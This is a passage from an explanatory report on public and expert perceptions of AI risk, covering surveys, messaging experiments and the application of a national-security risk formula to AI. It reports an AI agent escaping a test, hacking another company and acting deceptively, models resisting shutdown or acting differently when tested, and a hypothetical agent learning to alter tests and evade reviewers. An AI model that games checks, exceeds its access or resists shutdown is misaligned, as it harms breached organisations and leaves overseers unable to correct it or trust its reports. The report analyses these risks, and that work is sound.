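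Malicious use came first (10.6%), followed by misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). Existential risk got 3.4%, or about 126 people. O'Donovan and colleagues offer this result as a corrective to the prominence of extinction in the public debate. The result is good evidence that extinction was not at the front of most researchers' minds in 2024.

The 3% figure depends somewhat on how the team drew its categories. "Alignment and control" (4.0%) and human disempowerment (1.0%) were counted separately. The three together come to 8.4% at most (an answer could count in more than one), which would put them fourth on the list. Karanam acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% is an incomplete measure for this reason. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, also noticed that few of the researchers who feared misuse said who would misuse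 AI or for what. A typical answer was that AI is a powerful tool that could fall into the wrong hands. Many experts therefore gave as little detail as the public about who would act, with what aim and by what route, at least when they had only a line or two to write in.

The 3% also doesn't show how probable researchers think extinction is. If 100 researchers all put the chance at 10%, three might name extinction as their greatest worry while the other 97 name disinformation because it is already happening. In another group of 100, three might put the chance at 10% and name extinction, while the rest put it at zero. In both groups, 3% worry most about extinction, but the average probability is 10% in the first and 0.3% in the second. The question only compares each person's worries with one another, so it has the same limit as the American poll on the single most likely cause of extinction.

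*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey led by Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts, did ask for probabilities. In 2023, its 2,778 respondents answered one of three versions of a question about AI causing human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median answers were 5%, 5% and 10%, and between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the version, put the chance at 10% or more. But when asked how much concern various other scenarios deserved, 86% said false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern, the highest share for any of those scenarios. O'Donovan's respondents gave similar answers, so the two surveys don't contradict each other.

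Critics have also criticized the probability question. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, who refused to take part after reading the questionnaire. He thinks asking about extinction this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. Grace replies in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that the invitation didn't mention risk, and that the median answer was still 5% among researchers who had given little or no thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines.

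This is a good answer to the charge that worried people were more likely to take the survey, but a weaker answer to the concern about the question's wording. People who have hardly thought about a subject may well write 5% because it looks like a modest number. Grace's paper cites an experiment by Karger and colleagues in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the question was worded. Giving respondents examples of other unlikely events lowered their estimates sharply.

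Both surveys also had low response rates. Grace's was 15%. O'Donovan and colleagues report 7.6% for theirs, which matches the number of people who started the questionnaire. AI Impacts puts the rate for that same survey at 4%, which matches the number whose answers O'Donovan and colleagues used.

### Mistaken, or counting other things

Since the first psychometric studies, scholars have argued about how to interpret such gaps. Some think laypeople are attempting the same calculation as experts and getting it wrong. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, for example, argues that people feeling strong emotion focus on how bad an outcome would be and neglect how unlikely it is. Many AI researchers seem to agree. In Grace's survey, 55% attributed people's concerns about future AI risks to misunderstandings of AI research, to a large extent or almost entirely.

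Slovic has long argued that laypeople mean something broader by "risk" than experts do, and that expert estimates leave out things laypeople are right to care about. Suppose two factories are each expected to kill one person a year. At the first, the victims are workers who know the danger and get extra pay for it. At the second, they are children living downwind, whose parents never agreed to the danger. Someone can accept that the expected deaths are equal and still call the second factory the greater risk, because they are also counting fairness and consent.

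The scenario of extinction within ten years fits Sunstein's view better. Whether it happens is a question of fact, and a lack of consent doesn't make it more likely. If the public rates it much higher than experts do, one group is further from the truth, and it is more likely the public.

But we can only call a judgement distorted if we have an accurate one to compare it with. Slovic's experts had death statistics for cars and X-rays, and nobody has anything like that for advanced AI. In the 14 months between Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys, researchers' estimates of when AI would match humans moved 13 to 48 years earlier, depending on how the question was worded. People who know how to build AI also may not have studied its dangers. Many of the 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. The expert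 ratings are probably more accurate than the public's about how AI works, but they are a poor standard for judging predictions of its eventual outcome.

The ratings on jobs fit Slovic's view. Experts thought it more likely than the public did that AI would destroy many jobs, so the public can hardly be exaggerating the danger. But experts rated this outcome as roughly neutral, at 3, while the public rated it at −34. The two groups disagree about whether the job losses would be bad, and perhaps about who would be harmed. For the scenario that AI "threatens my professional future", experts rated their personal risk at −13 and the public rated theirs at 15. Both may be right, since a professor of machine learning may have a safer job than a translator.

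Experts themselves do consider consent and fairness, though. They rated the personal risk from AI that "knows everything about me" at 74, compared with the public's 61, and were more inclined to expect AI to favour some groups over others. Researchers in O'Donovan's survey and the British public in an official 2023 survey chose the same three leading harms from a list: disinformation, use of data without consent, and cybercrime. About two-thirds of the researchers wanted some limit on companies training AI on publicly available text and images. Anyone who reduces a danger to a probability and a number of deaths leaves out consent, whether they are an expert or a layperson.

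Trust is harder to classify because it involves both facts and values. Most Americans have little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. If those leaders would cut corners on safety, their systems are more likely to do harm, and a distrustful person's higher estimate of the risk is more accurate. But if the distrust is only dislike, the higher estimate is a result of the affect heuristic.

Ratings like those in the German study can't separate these possibilities, because a single "risk" rating may combine a forecast, a complaint about unfairness and a general dislike of AI. To test whether consent matters, a researcher could describe the same AI system for diagnosing cancer, with the same error rate, to all participants, but tell half that patients had agreed to the use of their records and half that the patients were never asked. If the second group rated the system riskier, consent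 would be part of what people mean by risk, and better information about error rates wouldn't remove the difference. The same test on experts would show whether they mean something narrower.

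## What happens when people are told that AI could be catastrophic

Experiments can isolate the effect of warnings about AI in a way that polls taken after the warnings of September 2026 can't. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. Two other studies address the same question without a control group. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked Americans which warnings they found most compelling. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* recorded what an audience at Harvard thought before and after a talk.

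| | Hoes and Gilardi | Trippenbach and colleagues | *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Three randomised experiments with control groups | Repeated choices between messages | Same questions before and after |
| Sample | 10,800 people online in the US and UK | 1,063 Americans online | 89 of about 180 people at a public talk |
| Treatment | Five news headlines with their opening lines | 18 short messages on six themes | About an hour of talk, discussion and questions |
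| Outcome | Ratings of what AI could cause, how likely it is and how much it would matter | The most and least compelling message in each set | Probability of extinction or severe disempowerment |
| Main result | AI's perceived capacity to cause catastrophe rose by 0.25 to 0.28 on a five-point scale | Jobs came first, existential risk last | Median rose from 50% to 70%, mean from 50.5% to 56.9% |

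### Whether extinction headlines crowd out present harms

Critics say that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI is already doing. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to these critics, quotes an editorial in *Nature* that called such warnings fearmongering and urged people to discuss present risks instead. If the critics are right, reading about a machine takeover would make people worry less about biased hiring software.

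Hoes and Gilardi tested this three times between February and June 2024, with new participants each time. One group read headlines about existential risk, a second about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about AI's benefits. The control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the headlines would differ in subject but not tone.

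The existential headlines made people rate AI as slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The average rating rose by 0.25 points, the same as if one reader in four had moved up one point and the rest had not changed.

The article gives seven estimates of how the same headlines changed ratings of present harms, and six are increases. The exception comes from the second experiment, where the perceived impact of present harms fell by 0.42 on a ten-point scale. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests we would expect three or four false alarms at the usual 5% threshold (69 × 0.05) even if the headlines had no effect. After they corrected for the number of tests, the fall narrowly missed significance. In their third experiment, with 4,800 people, perceived impact rose by 0.11 instead. The p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 either way,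 so the true effect could still be a fall of about 0.2.

A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further, concluding that the distraction claim "simply is not true". But the experiments measured only readers' worries. A newspaper has one lead story a day and a parliament has limited hours, so extinction risk could still push present harms off their agendas, even if readers can worry about both.

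Participants in every group thought present harms were more likely than existential ones, but rated the impact of the two about equally. Taken literally, these ratings make a biased algorithm about as serious as a catastrophe for humanity. Some participants probably weren't picturing the scenarios they were rating, as with the Germans who rated surveillance worse than the destruction of humanity.

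### How extinction came last in a message test

Trippenbach and colleagues tested messages on 20 and 21 October 2025 using maximum difference scaling. Each respondent saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each. Three messages covered each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

A simple way to score a message is to subtract its "least" picks from its "most" picks and divide by the number of times it appeared. A message that appeared 3,000 times, with 900 "most" picks and 600 "least" picks, would score 0.1. Since every "most" pick comes with a "least" pick, the scores average out to around zero. They rank the 18 messages against each other but don't measure whether any of them would get people to contact their representative.

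Of the six themes, jobs came first, children second and existential risk last, though existential risk came fourth among people aged 18 to 24. This is decent evidence about which of these 18 messages Americans prefer, but weaker evidence about what would make them act, because the researchers didn't measure any action. In their focus groups, people cared a lot about jobs but rarely connected them with politics, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

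The paper also recommends campaigning on relationships and mental health, but the message test doesn't support this. Relationships were not one of the six themes, and mental health scored poorly, mostly because of one message about an AI therapist. The evidence for both comes largely from a separate survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, in which 60% were concerned about AI's effect on relationships and 57% about its effect on jobs.

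It is a little surprising that extinction ranked last, since it should arouse so much dread. Trippenbach and colleagues offer three explanations: people avoid reminders of death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they have no personal experience to relate extinction to. The researchers admit they have no direct evidence that any of these applies to AI. The first explanation fits badly with their best example of public interest, a surge in online searches after news reports linked chatbots to teenagers' suicides. The third explanation fits better. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment with 1,794 people in which a story about one victim raised concern slightly more than statistics about the same risk.

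The researchers have an interest in the outcome. Trippenbach works for the Seismic Foundation, which wants the public to press for action on AI, and one co-author works for the campaign agency Blue State. They take the risk of extinction seriously, so they have no obvious motive to play it down, but they are defending a campaign strategy as well as reporting a test.

A later British trial comes closer to measuring action. According to *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology founder, the Social Change Lab randomly assigned 3,467 adults in March 2026 to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100 on the Lab's index, jobs 58, relationships 38 and extinction 14. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, but the essay doesn't break this figure down by harm, so we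 can't tell whether people who had read about extinction signed less often. The Lab also wants to help campaigners, and in Manifund's *How to mobilize people on AI risk* it asked donors to fund evidence that AI safety groups could use immediately. Still, the American and British studies used quite different methods and both ranked extinction last, which makes that result more believable. Their results for jobs were less consistent, since jobs ranked first in the American test but well behind the environment in Britain.

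### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his book with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, partly with counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Kestin and Soares also wrote the paper about the survey, so Soares helped assess his own talk.

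The rise in the median from 50% to 70% is large partly because of the answer options. People chose among seven bands, such as 40–60% and 60–80%, and the paper reports the midpoint of the band. The median could therefore move only in large steps, and it rose by a whole band once enough people had crossed 60%. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and six went down. The mean, which rose by about six points, is a better summary of the change.

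The people who chose to attend the talk were not typical of the public. Before it began, 93% of them already agreed with the CAIS statement on extinction, and their median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. In the Harvard version, people were told to assume that nobody would interfere much with the companies, which probably raised their answers. The talk might have less effect on people who would never choose to attend, or it might have more, since newcomers had more room to change. Among the 15 attendees who had heard only a little about the subject, answers rose by 12 points on average. None of the ten self-described experts gave a higher answer after the talk, and two gave a lower one.

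Without a control group, it is also unclear what changed people's minds. Some may have wanted to agree with a speaker they had just heard, or may have thought harder about the question the second time. Outside news is unlikely to have changed their minds within an hour. Kestin and Soares could have ruled out the effect of answering twice by having half the audience hear a talk on another subject and then answer the same questions. A talk by a sceptic would have tested how far an audience agrees with whoever is speaking.

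Asking people the same question twice is at least better than asking them whether their views have changed. In a pilot described in *Effective AI Outreach*, 79% of participants said that about three minutes of material on catastrophic risk had made them more concerned. At Harvard, where participants answered the same question twice, only 33% gave a higher probability after an hour.

### Alarm, or an account of how it would happen

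All these studies measured how worried people were or which message they preferred. None recorded who participants thought would cause the catastrophe, or how. Soares may well have given his audience a clearer picture of how extinction could happen, but the survey covered only a probability, a level of confidence and a view on priorities. Warnings can evidently raise concern a little, but whether they change people's mental models is still mostly untested.

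Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) gives the best hint that an explanation works differently from an alarm. In July, the firm's focus groups heard a script that cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives didn't. For the August groups, the firm replaced the executives' warnings with an account of a model's escape at OpenAI that summer, in which it hacked the AI company Hugging Face and acted deceptively. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. The August groups found catastrophes plausible that the July groups had treated as conjecture.

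Unlike the executives' warnings, the incident gave participants an actor, a route and something like a warning sign. But Engagious had no control group, spoke to different people in each round and also changed other parts of the script. The August version compared the danger to science fiction, and participants named *The Terminator*, *2001* and several other films in response. Some may have added a real event to a film plot they already had in mind, without forming a new picture of AI.

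A plain definition can also change how people think AI works. In the FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026), 250 people answered questions about AI before and after reading one of five definitions of it as a process that finds patterns in data. Afterwards, 21% said their understanding had changed, and the two best definitions made people less inclined to see AI as conscious. One of those two included a statement that AI has no awareness, so people may only have repeated it. The other didn't mention awareness, so its effect is more interesting. The institute's main subject was bias, though, and people who come to see AI as a pattern-finder might find loss of control harder to imagine.

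Rethink Priorities found that people who rejected the CAIS statement most often did so because they had other priorities. About 23% didn't believe AI would cause extinction, and 9% expected it to stay under human control. A convincing explanation of how AI could cause extinction might change the minds of the last two groups, but it would do little to persuade people who accept the danger and care more about something else.

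Neither the headline experiments nor the Harvard survey followed up with participants, so the effects may have been brief. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which covers persuasion in general, conversations with an AI moved opinions by 12.9 percentage points at first but by 1.9 points at follow-up. If the Harvard effect shrank by the same proportion, the average rise of about six points would fall to about one.

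A single experiment could test whether explaining the threat changes how people picture it and whether the effect lasts. Researchers could tell one group only that AI might kill everyone, give a second group a step-by-step account of how, and tell a third nothing. On the same day and again a month later, they would ask everyone to describe in their own words who would cause the harm, how, and what warning signs would come first.

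### Catastrophe first or everyday harm first

Campaigners disagree about which harm to mention first. ControlAI, a British non-profit, leads with extinction. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that it pays popular YouTube creators to make videos about the danger, one of which got 1.6 million views. The videos on ControlAI's own channel got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. Views don't show that anyone was persuaded, but people have to hear of a danger before they can demand protection from it. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* was similarly meant to make the most severe risks easier to talk about. Extinction can also work well with a small audience. Even the essay that cites the British trial credits ControlAI's three-person team with winning over more than a hundred parliamentarians.

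The opposing camp, which includes that essay and Trippenbach's paper, would start with harms people already care about. Its members argue that public anger about jobs or children would lead to rules on safety testing, independent audits and liability that would also protect against catastrophe. The essay's example is Molly Russell, a British teenager whose death a coroner linked partly to online content. Her father campaigned about children and social media, but his campaign helped bring about the Online Safety Act, a much broader law that the regulator can extend without new legislation. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* adds that common worries about jobs, cyberattacks and surveillance are already connected to loss of control.

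This strategy may fail because the remedy people get depends on what they complain about. Blocking a data centre to protect a town's water supply, for example, does not make any AI model safer. Trippenbach and colleagues concede that a campaign about chatbots and children could lead only to age limits.

Some of the essay's evidence is also weaker than it looks. It contrasts about 300 people at a London protest over extinction risk with more than 1,800 signatures against a data centre in a Pennsylvania town, but signing a petition takes much less effort than attending a protest. It also reports, citing the Seismic Foundation, that concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, but Trippenbach's paper, which draws on the same Seismic survey, describes that concern as steady at around 60%.

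Who gives a warning may matter as much as its content. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, points out that a warning about extinction also advertises how powerful the product is. Listeners who suspect this have good reason to discount such a warning from the head of an AI company, as the conservatives in July may have done.

Campaigners can raise more than one kind of harm. Gilardi says in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that the debate shouldn't be "either-or", and his experiments give little reason to think that worrying about one kind of harm makes people worry less about the other. The script Engagious recommends starts with jobs, children and privacy, then moves to the escaped model, and ends with catastrophe and specific rules. In the July groups, people supported those rules whether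 or not they feared a catastrophe, so campaigners who want only the rules can probably leave extinction out. They need to include it if they also want people to understand the danger, because a message about unemployment won't teach anyone how an AI system might escape human control.

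## Applying the national-security risk formula to AI

Campaigners need a clear account of how an AI system might escape human control, and so do the officials who would have to deal with it. The standard method in national-security planning is to break a risk into threat, vulnerability and consequence and multiply the three. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) applies this formula to AI in *Converging Risks* (2026). Scientists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded FAS in 1945, and it is now a think tank that studies global catastrophes. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns about the dangers of AI, helped fund the work, and more than 300 people attended the workshops behind it.

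### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

The formula is:

*risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence*

Threat covers the actors who might do harm, with their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers the weaknesses that would let them succeed, and consequence is the harm that follows if they do. FAS defines threat using Singer's older formula, capability multiplied by intent.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that a ransomware gang attacks a group of hospitals in a given year, a 20% chance that the attack succeeds, and £10 million of damage if it does. The expected loss is 0.5 × 0.2 × £10 million, or £1 million a year. Then the gang starts using AI to write its phishing emails, and the chance of an attack rises to 80%. The hospitals have meanwhile connected an AI assistant to their patient records, which gives attackers another way in and raises the chance of success to 30%. Staff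 have also come to depend on the assistant, so a successful attack now costs £15 million. The expected loss is now 0.8 × 0.3 × £15 million, or £3.6 million a year, which is more than triple the original figure even though no single term grew by more than 60%.

FAS warns that AI can affect all three terms at once in this way. The formula also helps planners see where to intervene. The hospitals can do little about the gang, but halving the 30% would halve their expected loss. Similarly, polio vaccination made people less vulnerable without eliminating the virus, and Cold War hotlines made the superpowers less likely to misread each other.

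The arithmetic works because two of the terms are probabilities and the third is an amount of money. Planners often have only scores from 1 to 5, which put things in order without saying how far apart they are. Multiplying such scores can mislead, as in this invented comparison:

| | Threat | Vulnerability | Consequence | Product of scores | Expected yearly loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online fraud | 4 (50% a year) | 3 (20%) | 2 (£1 million) | 24 | £100,000 |
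| Sabotage of the power grid | 1 (1% a year) | 3 (20%) | 5 (£1 billion) | 15 | £2 million |

The scores rank fraud first, although the expected loss from sabotage is 20 times as large. This matters for AI because its worst outcomes are probably rare and enormous, and a five-point scale shrinks the difference between a large loss and an enormous one.

FAS calls the formula a heuristic, mainly because its three terms affect each other. If one hospital improves its defences, the gang may attack another instead, leaving the region no safer. A single figure for consequence also leaves out a lot, so FAS would describe a harm by its size, how soon it comes, how long it lasts, and how deeply it affects politics, the economy and society. A day without electricity and a slow loss of trust in elections might cost the same in pounds but need quite different remedies.

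### Mirage, normal technology or autonomous power

Anyone who fills in the threat term has to decide who the actor is, and people who work on AI disagree about that. FAS sorts them into three camps, although many people hold a mixture of the views:

| View | Who or what acts | Compared with | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mirage | Companies, investors, officials and users | Cryptocurrency, earlier AI booms | Fraud, wasted investment, systems that don't work |
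| Normal technology | People and institutions that use AI | Steam power, electricity | Misplaced trust, fragile systems in critical services, more capable criminals |
| Autonomous power | Increasingly, the AI systems themselves | Evolution, pandemics | Loss of control, concentration of power |

Someone in the mirage camp might look at the OpenAI agents that escaped a test and hacked Hugging Face and see a careless firm that also has an interest in making its product look powerful. Someone who thinks of AI as normal technology would see an organisation that gave a capable tool too much access and too little supervision. In the autonomous-power view, the agents are the important actors because they found a route nobody had told them to take.

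All three people could agree on every fact of the incident. Two officials can still fill in the formula differently, because one is looking at the model and the other at the company that ran it. The two camps do disagree about how quickly AI will change society. Most people in the normal-technology camp expect the change to take decades, as institutions slowly adapt, while the autonomous-power camp thinks drastic change is plausible within years.

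FAS largely sets the mirage view aside when it analyses global risks. This seems right. ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* reports that AI has helped the British government find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in its own computer systems, which makes the technology hard to dismiss as hype. The mirage camp's warnings about fraud and bad purchases are still useful, but they have little to do with catastrophe.

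### When the system itself may be the threat

If AI is a normal technology, a human supplies the intent and AI adds to that person's capability, so the usual formula needs no change. The view of AI as an autonomous power adds a question about control, because a weakness in how people train or supervise a system could make the system itself a threat.

FAS describes three stages at which this could happen: training, oversight and deployment. Suppose a company trains an AI agent to repair software and rewards it whenever the repaired program passes its tests. The agent discovers that altering the tests is sometimes easier than repairing the program. Reviewers notice the crude alterations and penalise them, so the training now favours alterations that reviewers miss. The company then gives the agent passwords, a long memory and access to its cloud computers, because these make it much more useful.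 The company now has an agent inside its network that has learned to succeed by evading checks, even though nobody has attacked the company or given the agent a harmful goal. FAS compares such a system to an untrustworthy employee, who is dangerous because the employer has already given them access.

The agent in this example has no wish to hurt anyone. Researchers who worry about intent are usually concerned with convergent instrumental goals rather than malice. These are intermediate steps that would help with almost any final goal. An agent told to cure a disease and an agent told to maximise profits would both do better with more computing power, and neither could finish its task if someone switched it off. Both might therefore resist being switched off, despite their unrelated goals.

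In controlled experiments, some models have manipulated the conditions of a test or resisted shutdown. Critics reply that many of these experiments used artificial situations, or prompts that practically invited the behaviour. FAS cites a paper by Christopher Summerfield and colleagues that compares this research to earlier attempts to teach language to apes. A model that can scheme in a situation researchers designed to elicit it may never do so in ordinary use.

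The incidents of 2026 weaken part of this objection. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face's production database, and ITPro reports that four versions of Anthropic's Claude also breached other organisations' systems. The victims were real, whatever the models were supposed to be doing. But the incidents don't settle the question of intent, since a model may break into a database simply because that is the quickest way to finish its task.

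An analyst can avoid the question of intent by estimating how often a system exceeds its authority and how often anyone stops it. Suppose a company's agents carry out a million tasks a day and exceed their authority in one task out of 100,000, and its monitoring catches 90% of these cases. There would then be ten cases a day, and monitoring would miss one of them (1,000,000 × 0.00001 × 0.1). Most would probably be trivial, so the analyst would still have to estimate the harm. The measured rate may also be too low, because some models recognise when they are being tested and behave differently. Still, a company can measure such rates at least roughly, which nobody can do for intent.

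If planners required intent, an AI system without it would get a threat score of zero, like the flood in Singer's formula. The wider formula can cover loss of control only if planners count something without intent as a threat. FAS offers two precedents, the NotPetya computer worm of 2017 and the Covid virus, which both copied themselves and spread beyond anyone's control. The worm did more than $10 billion of damage, and the pandemic cost more than $10 trillion.

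Loss of control could also happen without any single system breaking free. In what researchers call gradual disempowerment, people hand over one decision after another to AI systems that they understand less and less. This scenario involves no attack and has no obvious candidate for the formula's threat term, although the consequence could be as large as in a sudden takeover.

### Where the hostile state is a good model, and where it isn't

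A government that uses AI as a weapon easily fits the old picture of a hostile state. According to Boston 25 News' *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects Russia and China to use AI routinely to pursue their geopolitical aims. The actors, aims and route are all familiar, since the centre thinks hackers will mostly use AI to do more of what they already do. That may be too cautious, because a week before the centre said so, AI had helped find two critical flaws in a programming language that 70% of the world's websites depend on. The possible harms include power cuts and empty shops. Network intrusions serve as warning signs, and the centre would help respond. All six questions have an answer, and AI mainly adds to the capability of a known adversary.

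Governments can also test AI capability directly, which they couldn't do with Soviet missiles. Britain's AI Security Institute, for example, can examine the leading American models before their release. But the results need careful interpretation because, as FAS points out, a high score on virology questions doesn't show that a model can help someone make a dangerous virus.

The comparison works much less well when an AI system acts outside human control. It is harder to say who the actor is. A state has one government, but a model can run as thousands of copies with different instructions, and anyone who steals its weights (the numbers that encode what it has learned) can start more. The harm might also come from several systems that each behave as intended but interact badly. The copies also have no home territory whose border an army could watch. The largest models do need data centres,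 but many of these are in friendly countries and serve ordinary customers.

For Americans, the maker of an AI system is likely to be a domestic company whose products their own government buys, not a foreign enemy. Britain depends largely on companies in other countries, which its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, has called a question of both national security and democratic power. But most of the leading companies are American, and so based in an allied country. Their products are also useful every day, whereas the Soviet Union was never useful to most people in the West. Cutting off a widely used AI system could stop work in hospitals and offices, so a government would hesitate to do it on an ambiguous warning.

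It is also doubtful that an AI system can be deterred. A government can be deterred because it has cities, armies and leaders to lose, but nobody knows what an AI system would treat as a loss. FAS notes that deterrence and arms control require an actor that others can identify, reassure, bargain with and hold to account. If a system avoids shutdown so that it can finish its task, threatening to shut it down might only teach it to hide its mistakes. Deterrence should work better on the company, which can lose money in court.

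Warning signs are the easiest part of the model to adapt. A government could watch for failed safety tests, unexplained attempts to gain access, and near misses, the way it watches for troop movements. But AI companies hold most of this evidence, so the public and even the government may never see it unless the law requires companies to report it.

### Whether to plan for AI as an adversary

Engineers have good reason to plan as if a capable AI system were an adversary, because ordinary safety calculations assume that things fail at random. If a system has three independent safeguards and each fails once in a hundred times, all three fail together only once in a million. But an agent searching for a way through can keep trying. Over a million attempts, its chance of succeeding at least once is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000, or about 63%. A clever agent would need far fewer because it would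 learn from its failures. This argument requires only that the agent have a goal the safeguards obstruct and the persistence to look for gaps, whether or not it is conscious or feels hatred.

Security planners have also long prepared for what a rival could do, whatever it currently seems to want. The same caution suits an AI system, because an update can change its behaviour overnight. The precautions would be much the same as those against a dishonest employee, such as limited permissions, independent monitoring, good records and a reliable way to cut off access. They would also help against a hacker who hijacked the system, so they would be useful even if the system itself never misbehaved.

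Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who argue in a 2025 essay that AI is a normal technology, reject this picture. In a passage that FAS quotes, they object to treating AI as "a separate species, a highly autonomous, potentially superintelligent entity". In their view, AI could still be as important as electricity, but people and institutions would remain the actors. If so, it would be a mistake to blame the machine for harm. When a hospital relies on a faulty diagnostic system, the managers who bought it and the company that sold it should answer for it, though both would have a reason to claim that the system had gone rogue.

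If severe harm requires wide adoption, slow-moving institutions will give society time to correct its mistakes, as the normal-technology camp expects. But slow adoption is little protection against a system that is already dangerous inside the company that builds it. The OpenAI agents caused trouble from inside their developer's test, before any hospital or bank had decided whether to adopt them.

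Using an adversary model could also do political damage, even if the danger is real. Governments that regard a technology as a weapon tend to restrict who may build it, keep what they know secret and rely on a few trusted suppliers. FAS itself recommends delaying and restricting broad access to capabilities that help attackers. Each measure may be sensible, but together they could leave a few companies and agencies in control of the most powerful systems, with fewer outsiders able to check what those organizations do. Concentration of power is one of the main dangers in the autonomous-power view, so a security policy could increase that danger even as it reduces the risk of losing control to machines.

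Presenting AI as an enemy could also feed a race to build it. FAS warns that leaders who believe a rival may gain a permanent lead in AI have reasons to release systems faster, weaken safety rules and even disrupt the rival's data centres. Convincing a government that AI is powerful enough to be an enemy also suggests that AI could help defeat the government's other enemies. Because China fits the image of an enemy far better than software does, the government might end up fearing China and rushing to build AI. This outcome is not inevitable, since even the hostile governments of the Cold War agreed on hotlines and treaties to avoid an accidental war.

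The arguments on the two sides mostly concern different decisions. A developer that assumes in tests that its AI system will look for gaps loses some time and convenience, but the assumption is worth making even if it turns out to be wrong. Basing foreign policy on the same assumption could lead to secrecy and haste that would be hard to reverse. A developer can therefore treat its own models as potential adversaries without anyone asking the public to picture AI as another Soviet Union.

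### Where governments put AI on their lists

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) published its annual threat assessment in March. Its main concerns at home are organised crime, drug trafficking, migration, Islamist terrorism, competition between major powers, and weapons of mass destruction. AI and quantum computing share a separate chapter on technological challenges. Much of the AI section is about the country's lead over its rivals, especially China, which aims to overtake the United States by 2030. The agencies also describe how AI can help choose military targets, design weapons and hack. The cyber threats in the assessment come from China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and criminal groups.

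The U.S. Intelligence Community does say in that section that humans must "maintain control of the machines", and that engineers need to reduce the risks of AI autonomy before the military and intelligence agencies use such systems widely. But it doesn't explain there how control might be lost or who would act if it were. This may be partly because the assessment mainly covers threats in the coming year. The headline of Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) suggests a stronger warning, but the article more accurately calls AI a major subtheme. American intelligence agencies mainly see AI as something states compete over and a tool for winning that competition.

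The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026*, published on 14 July as the public version of a classified assessment, rates risks by likelihood and impact. This approach doesn't require an adversary, so the register can include both storms and terrorists. In principle, loss of control would fit such a list much more easily than a list of hostile actors.

The seven risks added in 2026 include interference in British democracy and cyberattacks on water supplies, police systems and data infrastructure. The Cabinet Office's *Risk of democratic interference added to National Risk Register* mentions AI as background to the new cyber risks because it is making attacks more common and more sophisticated. In these cases, the attacker is still a person or a state. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the update to Parliament, said that AI gives criminals new ways to attack but also offers "huge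 opportunities" for the economy and security. In 2023, when AI first appeared in the register, Jones was an opposition MP. He complained then that the register "barely mentioned" AI and that ministers didn't know what to do about it, according to Tech Monitor's *AI, cybersecurity and drone attack threats pinpointed* (2023).

The UK Government's *Chronic risks analysis* (2025), which is separate from the main risk register, covers 26 medium- and long-term risks, and one of them is the impact of AI's use and capability, as BAE Systems' *Chronic risk in a digital age* notes. In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next edition of the main register would include scenarios of AI escaping human control. The security minister, Dan Jarvis, replied in a written answer to Parliament that the government kept all its risks under review, that the 2025 register had referred to AI as a chronic risk, and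 that the science and technology department had its own register of AI risks. The term "chronic" suits a gradual loss of skills or trust much better than a sudden escape, because emergency planners would need to know what to do in the first hour of an escape.

By October, Britain's government had begun to treat AI more like an actor. WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reports that the government is preparing for serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems, and Narayan told developers not to release systems they cannot adequately control. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, told ITPro that the plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers.

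Britain's preparations against hostile states are much further along. Defence Online (2026) reports that officials are revising the classified "War Books", which set out how departments should respond to direct threats to the country. In 2027, ministers and hundreds of officials will rehearse their response to hybrid attacks in the largest home defence exercise for decades.

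## Sorting AI risks by who is responsible and by what is harmed

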